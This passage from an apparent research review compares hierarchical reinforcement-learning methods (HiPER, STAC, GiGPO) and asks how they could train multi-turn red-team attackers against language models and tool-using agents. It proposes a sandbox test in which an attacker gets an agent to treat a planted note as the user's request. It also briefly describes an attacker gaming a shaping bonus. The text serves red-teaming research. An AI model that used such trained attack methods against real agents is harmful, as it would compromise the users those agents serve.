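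The per-turn reward would work better, because the value equation can pass a late reward back through the conversation. But the high-level critic would have no reward to pass back until an attack succeeded. If the system kept its penalty for harm in the attacker's own messages, every failed conversation would have a total reward of zero or less, and the blandest messages would score best.

The same critic ranks candidate messages during training. With no successes to learn from, it could rank them only by their expected penalty or by its random errors.

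The quality of the score seems to matter even in dialogue. When Belaire and colleagues trained attackers with different guard models, the success rate was about 75% with either size of Llama Guard 3, 69.4% with Llama Guard 2, and 62.2% with ShieldGemma, a small Google model.

### HiPER: subgoals that last several turns

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on ordinary tasks in which the main reward comes only at the end. Tasks ran for up to 50 turns in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and up to 15 in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

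At each turn in HiPER, a single language model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal itself, then an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoal "find a cup" may last for several turns, whereas a guide in Belaire and colleagues' attacker lasts for only one message. The same model acts as both planner and executor, but each role has its own advantage estimate.

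The critic estimates two values. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the expected return while it pursues subgoal $o$. If a subgoal lasts from turn $b$ until a new one replaces it at turn $b'$, the planner's credit starts from

$$\delta^{\text{high}} = \sum_{t=b}^{b'-1}\gamma^{\,t-b} r_t + \gamma^{\,b'-b}\, V^{\text{high}}(s_{b'}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_b).$$

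The whole stretch counts as one long step. For each action within it, the executor's credit starts from

$$\delta^{\text{low}}_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o),$$

where $V_{\text{next}}$ is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},o)$ until the last turn of the subgoal, when it becomes $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b'})$. HiPER then adds later terms of the same kind with shrinking weights. The executor's sum stops when the subgoal ends, while the planner's runs on over later subgoals. The decision to keep or switch gets

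$$\hat{A}^{\text{switch}}_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_{t-1})\big),$$

where $q_t$ is 1 for a switch and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_t$ is the probability of switching.

Here is an example with invented values and $\gamma = 1$. At the start, $V^{\text{high}}$ is 0.40. The agent chooses "find a cup", and $V^{\text{low}}$ is 0.45. $V^{\text{low}}$ falls to 0.42 when the agent opens an empty cupboard and rises to 0.50 when it checks the worktop. The agent then picks up a cup, after which a new subgoal would be worth 0.55. Before HiPER adds the later terms, the three actions get −0.03, +0.08 and +0.05, and the subgoal gets +0.15, although no reward has arrived yet. If continuing to look for a cup is now worth 0.35 and the agent had a 60% chance of switching, switching gets +0.08 and not switching gets −0.12.

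Choosing the subgoal contributed only 0.05 of its 0.15, and pursuing it well contributed the other 0.10. A single sample therefore still mixes the quality of the plan with the quality of its execution.

Peng and colleagues prove that, with an exact critic, the executor's advantage varies no more than a single-level learner's. In their proof, the single-level learner uses the full remaining return, with all its randomness, whereas HiPER replaces the return after the current subgoal with the critic's estimate. A single-level learner can also use a critic to reduce the randomness from later rewards, so some of the benefit in the proof may not require subgoals.

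### How much came from the second level

HiPER had the highest success rates with both sizes of Qwen2.5. GiGPO, in the third row, is a single-level method that compares actions taken from the same state.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
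| HiPER | 95.3% | 71.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

The other methods used an ordinary prompt for reasoning and an action, so HiPER differs from them in the table in both prompt and training method. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained the other methods with HiPER's prompt, which makes the agent write subgoals. These are the ALFWorld results for the 1.5B model.

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Subgoal prompt |
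|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not tested | 95.3% |
| HiPER without the penalty for keeping a subgoal | Not tested | 76.6% |

Asking for subgoals accounts for about 13 points of HiPER's 27-point lead over PPO. HiPER's lead over GiGPO shrinks to 4.2 points, based on three training runs of each. Peng and colleagues point to chores with several dependent steps as the clearest case for hierarchy, but GiGPO with subgoals did slightly better than HiPER on the chore that requires two objects (92.9% against 91.3%).

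The most surprising result is in the last row. HiPER normally penalizes the agent slightly whenever it keeps its subgoal, to make it explore others. Without this penalty, HiPER did worse than PPO with the same prompt. Assigning credit separately to planning and acting was not enough by itself to beat PPO in this test, though Peng and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs. As in Nachum and colleagues' robot tasks, exploration seems to explain much of the benefit.

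HiPER also depends on a good critic. When a 0.5B critic replaced the 1.5B one, overall success fell to 87.5%, and success on the two-object chore fell from 91.3% to 39.3%. With the 7B agent, a smaller critic lowered success only slightly.

### When to change the subgoal

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that HiPER often replaced its subgoals after one turn when run without the penalty for keeping them. By the end of training, it did this on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. If every subgoal lasts only one turn, the agent is planning afresh before each action, which a single-level agent can also do.

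Their method, STAC, changes only the credit for keeping or switching a subgoal. It subtracts 0.1 when the agent drops a subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has lasted eight turns or more. With a 0.6B Qwen3 model, early replacements in ALFWorld fell to 7% of turns, and success rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. GiGPO reached 59.1% and GRPO 37.5%, though some of that gap could again come from the prompt. A penalty of 0.4 reduced early replacements further, to 2%, but success was only 87.5%, so making subgoals last longer does not always help.

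The gain over HiPER is uncertain. Each method had three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 16 points. One HiPER run had also broken down by the end of training, with under 2% of its outputs in a valid format.

Peng and colleagues penalise keeping a subgoal, whereas STAC mostly reduces early switching, and both papers report higher success. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues did not test whether tuning HiPER's penalty would have worked as well as their method. The right time to switch probably depends on the model and the task.

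### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO gives credit to individual steps without a critic or subgoals. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start with a group of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. They then look for states that occur more than once and compare the actions taken from each. The advantage of action $a_t$ in attempt $i$ is

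$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E_i + \omega\,\frac{R^{(i)}_t - \mathrm{mean}_s}{F_s},$$

where $A^E_i$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt and $R^{(i)}_t$ is the discounted return from turn $t$. The mean covers every action that the group took from the same state $s$. The divisor $F_s$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1, and $\omega$ is a weight.

Suppose a shopping agent reaches the same search page three times. The first time, it opens the right item and earns a reward of 1 two steps later. The second time, it opens the wrong item, goes back, and earns the reward after four steps. The third time, it moves to the next page and never succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 0.90, 0.81 and 0, so GiGPO ranks the three choices correctly even though two of them ended in a purchase.

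This works because tasks like these are repetitive. More than 65% of states in ALFWorld recurred, often because the agent moved in loops. In Feng and colleagues' own comparison, the 1.5B model succeeded 72.8% of the time with GRPO and about 86% with GiGPO. GiGPO's extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step. Researchers were still using GiGPO for task agents in 2026, for example in *State2State*.

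An open conversation rarely returns to an earlier state, because its state is the entire transcript. Eight conversations about the same request share their opening state, but different first messages make every later transcript unique. Each later turn is therefore alone in its group and has a step advantage of zero, which leaves it only the credit that every turn in its conversation receives equally. At the first turn, the group consists of the eight conversations that GRPO already compares. If the only reward comes at the end, $\gamma$ and $\omega$ are 1, and the episode and step advantages use the same divisor, GiGPO would count the first turn's credit twice. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to GRPO when no states recur.

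Looser matching might help. Feng and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings, and *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) groups states for GiGPO when they are equivalent in meaning. In dialogue, however, similar replies can occur in different situations. A target may give the same stock refusal to a blunt opening as it does after four friendly turns, but the best next message may differ. An attacker can create identical states by rolling a conversation back or by branching, as DialTree does, but the target then has to produce more replies.

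### Planner–executor pairs in simulated networks

Arunesh Sinha, who co-wrote Belaire and colleagues' paper, also helped test two-level red-team agents outside dialogue. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that attack simulated computer networks guarded by trained defenders. The networks were CAGE-4, which is divided into security zones, and two versions of Cyberwheel, with 100 and 1,010 machines.

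Each agent pairs a planner with an executor. The planner picks a tactic, a part of the network and a level of risk, and the executor picks an action from a fixed list at every step. In the learned pairs, both are policies trained with PPO, while in the language-model pairs, both are frozen models with no training for the task. The learned pairs replanned every ten steps, or sooner if the defender reacted, or whenever a learned rule triggered it. The language models always replanned every ten steps.

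The table shows how often each pair disrupted at least one machine, over 200 attempts per setting.

| Pair | CAGE-4 | Cyberwheel, 100 machines | Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, every ten steps | 68.5% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Learned, sooner if the defender reacts | 72.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Learned, with a learned replanning rule | 78.5% | 51.0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss | 2.0% | 33.5% | 19.5% |
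| Foundation-Sec | 18.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepHat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned pairs did best in two networks but failed completely in the third, where Foundation-Sec, a language model specialised in security, did best. Specialised training alone does not explain the difference, because DeepHat is also a security model and never succeeded. A test in only one network could have favoured either kind of agent, depending on the network.

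These results can't show whether hierarchy helped, because the study includes no single-level agent for comparison, but they do show that a planner can be useless. When Shaikh and colleagues scrambled the learned planner's subgoals in CAGE-4, the executor took the same number of each kind of action. Its reward there did not depend on following the plan, a problem that Belaire and colleagues' similarity term is meant to prevent.

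The scrambling result also means that the CAGE-4 figures provide little evidence about when to replan. Each schedule had a separately trained executor, and Shaikh and colleagues attribute the differences in CAGE-4 to those executors. The schedules ranked in the opposite order on the 100-machine network.

Shaikh and colleagues recommend learned agents where rewards are frequent, but their own settings fit this advice poorly. In CAGE-4, the early stages of an attack earned nothing. In Cyberwheel, every stage earned points, yet on the largest network the learned pairs gained administrator rights in at most 3.5% of attempts, even though they took over a machine in every one. Foundation-Sec gained administrator rights in 91%.

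The points for early stages may even have been part of the problem. Each action that discovered machines earned 5 points, while gaining administrator rights earned 20 and disruption earned 50. The learned pairs discovered at least 21 machines per attempt on average. If each discovery took a separate action, discovery alone would have earned at least 105 points, more than the two later stages together. The researchers did not test this explanation, and similar rewards worked on the smaller network.

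Little of this applies directly to dialogue, where the attacker writes free text instead of choosing from a list and no simulator measures how close the target is to complying. Researchers could still use the scrambling test on the guides in a two-level attacker.

### What an extension would need

An attacker for tool-using agents would benefit from subgoals that a program can check, such as "the agent has opened the calendar entry". HiPER never checks whether the agent has met a subgoal. It relies on estimates from its critic, which needs some successes to learn from. Other useful subgoals, such as getting the agent to treat a note as part of the user's request, leave no trace in the software. A judge would have to decide whether the agent had met them, and the judge might be wrong.

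The attacker also needs a rule for when to change strategy, between writing a new guide for every message and choosing once per conversation, as RedTWIZ does. It could keep a subgoal until the check succeeds, the target refuses, or a turn limit runs out. The limit has to suit the length of the task. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues based theirs on 50 turns divided by the average number of subgoals in a solved task, which is 5.6 in ALFWorld and gives about nine turns per subgoal. The same calculation for a five-turn dialogue with two subgoals would allow only two or three.

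Training must also credit the attacker's messages for rewards that arrive after many tool calls the attacker doesn't choose. HiPER's planner formula suggests treating a message and everything the agent does before the attacker's next decision as one step. If each tool call counts as a turn, 40 calls at $\gamma = 0.99$ reduce a reward to 67% of its value, which favours quick attacks over reliable ones. Discounting once per attacker decision would avoid that. In a sandbox, a critic could also read the log after each call and estimate whether success had become more likely. This would help to locate where an attack failed, but only after the attacker had overcome the cold-start problem and succeeded at least occasionally.

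Finally, reaching subgoals must not pay by itself. Suppose opening the calendar entry earns 0.2 each time. The attacker could collect the bonus repeatedly by getting the agent to open and close the entry. Potential-based shaping, which Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues contrast with their own method, replaces the reward with

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\Phi$ measures progress. If $\Phi$ is 0.2 while the entry is open and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1$, opening it earns 0.2 and closing it costs 0.2. With $\Phi$ set to zero at the end of the task, the extra rewards in every attempt add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all attempts from the same start.

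This protection also means that all the totals are equal if every attempt fails, so GRPO with one advantage per conversation still learns nothing. Shaping helps only methods that give credit to separate turns. A bonus that distinguishes one failed conversation from another can speed up learning, but the attacker may learn to pursue the bonus instead of the goal.

### A test with growing delays

A direct test would compare single-level and two-level attackers in the same sandbox, with invented data, a harmless goal such as the blue calendar entry, and a program that checks the result. Each attacker would talk to the agent over several turns to give it a real choice of strategies.

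To test distant rewards, the experiment should vary how many good decisions the attacker must make to reach its goal, for example 2, 5, 10 and 20. Reporting the result later would not be enough, because with $\gamma = 1$, GRPO gives a conversation the same credit whether the result arrives at once or 50 steps later. Longer tasks are usually harder too, so the researchers would need to adjust the target's resistance until the untrained attacker succeeded about equally often at every length.

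Five versions would separate the likely causes of any difference:

- a single-level attacker with equal credit for every turn;
- the same attacker, writing a subgoal before each message;
- that attacker with a critic and ordinary PPO;
- a two-level attacker with separate credit for subgoals and messages;
- a two-level attacker trained with randomly chosen subgoals.

All five versions should start from the same language model and train with the same amount of computation, including any used for a critic. GRPO doesn't need a critic, so the versions without one could train on more conversations and would get more replies from the target. A second comparison should therefore give every version the same number of replies.

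The experiment would need many training runs, which would be expensive. If results varied between runs as much as DialTree's did on GPT-4o, the researchers would need about 23 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Testing for a larger difference first would require fewer runs.

If hierarchy helps with distant rewards, the two-level attacker's lead over the PPO version should widen as the number of decisions grows. A constant lead would suggest another cause, such as better exploration. The researchers should also scramble the trained attacker's subgoals. If its success rate doesn't change, the planner contributes nothing at test time.
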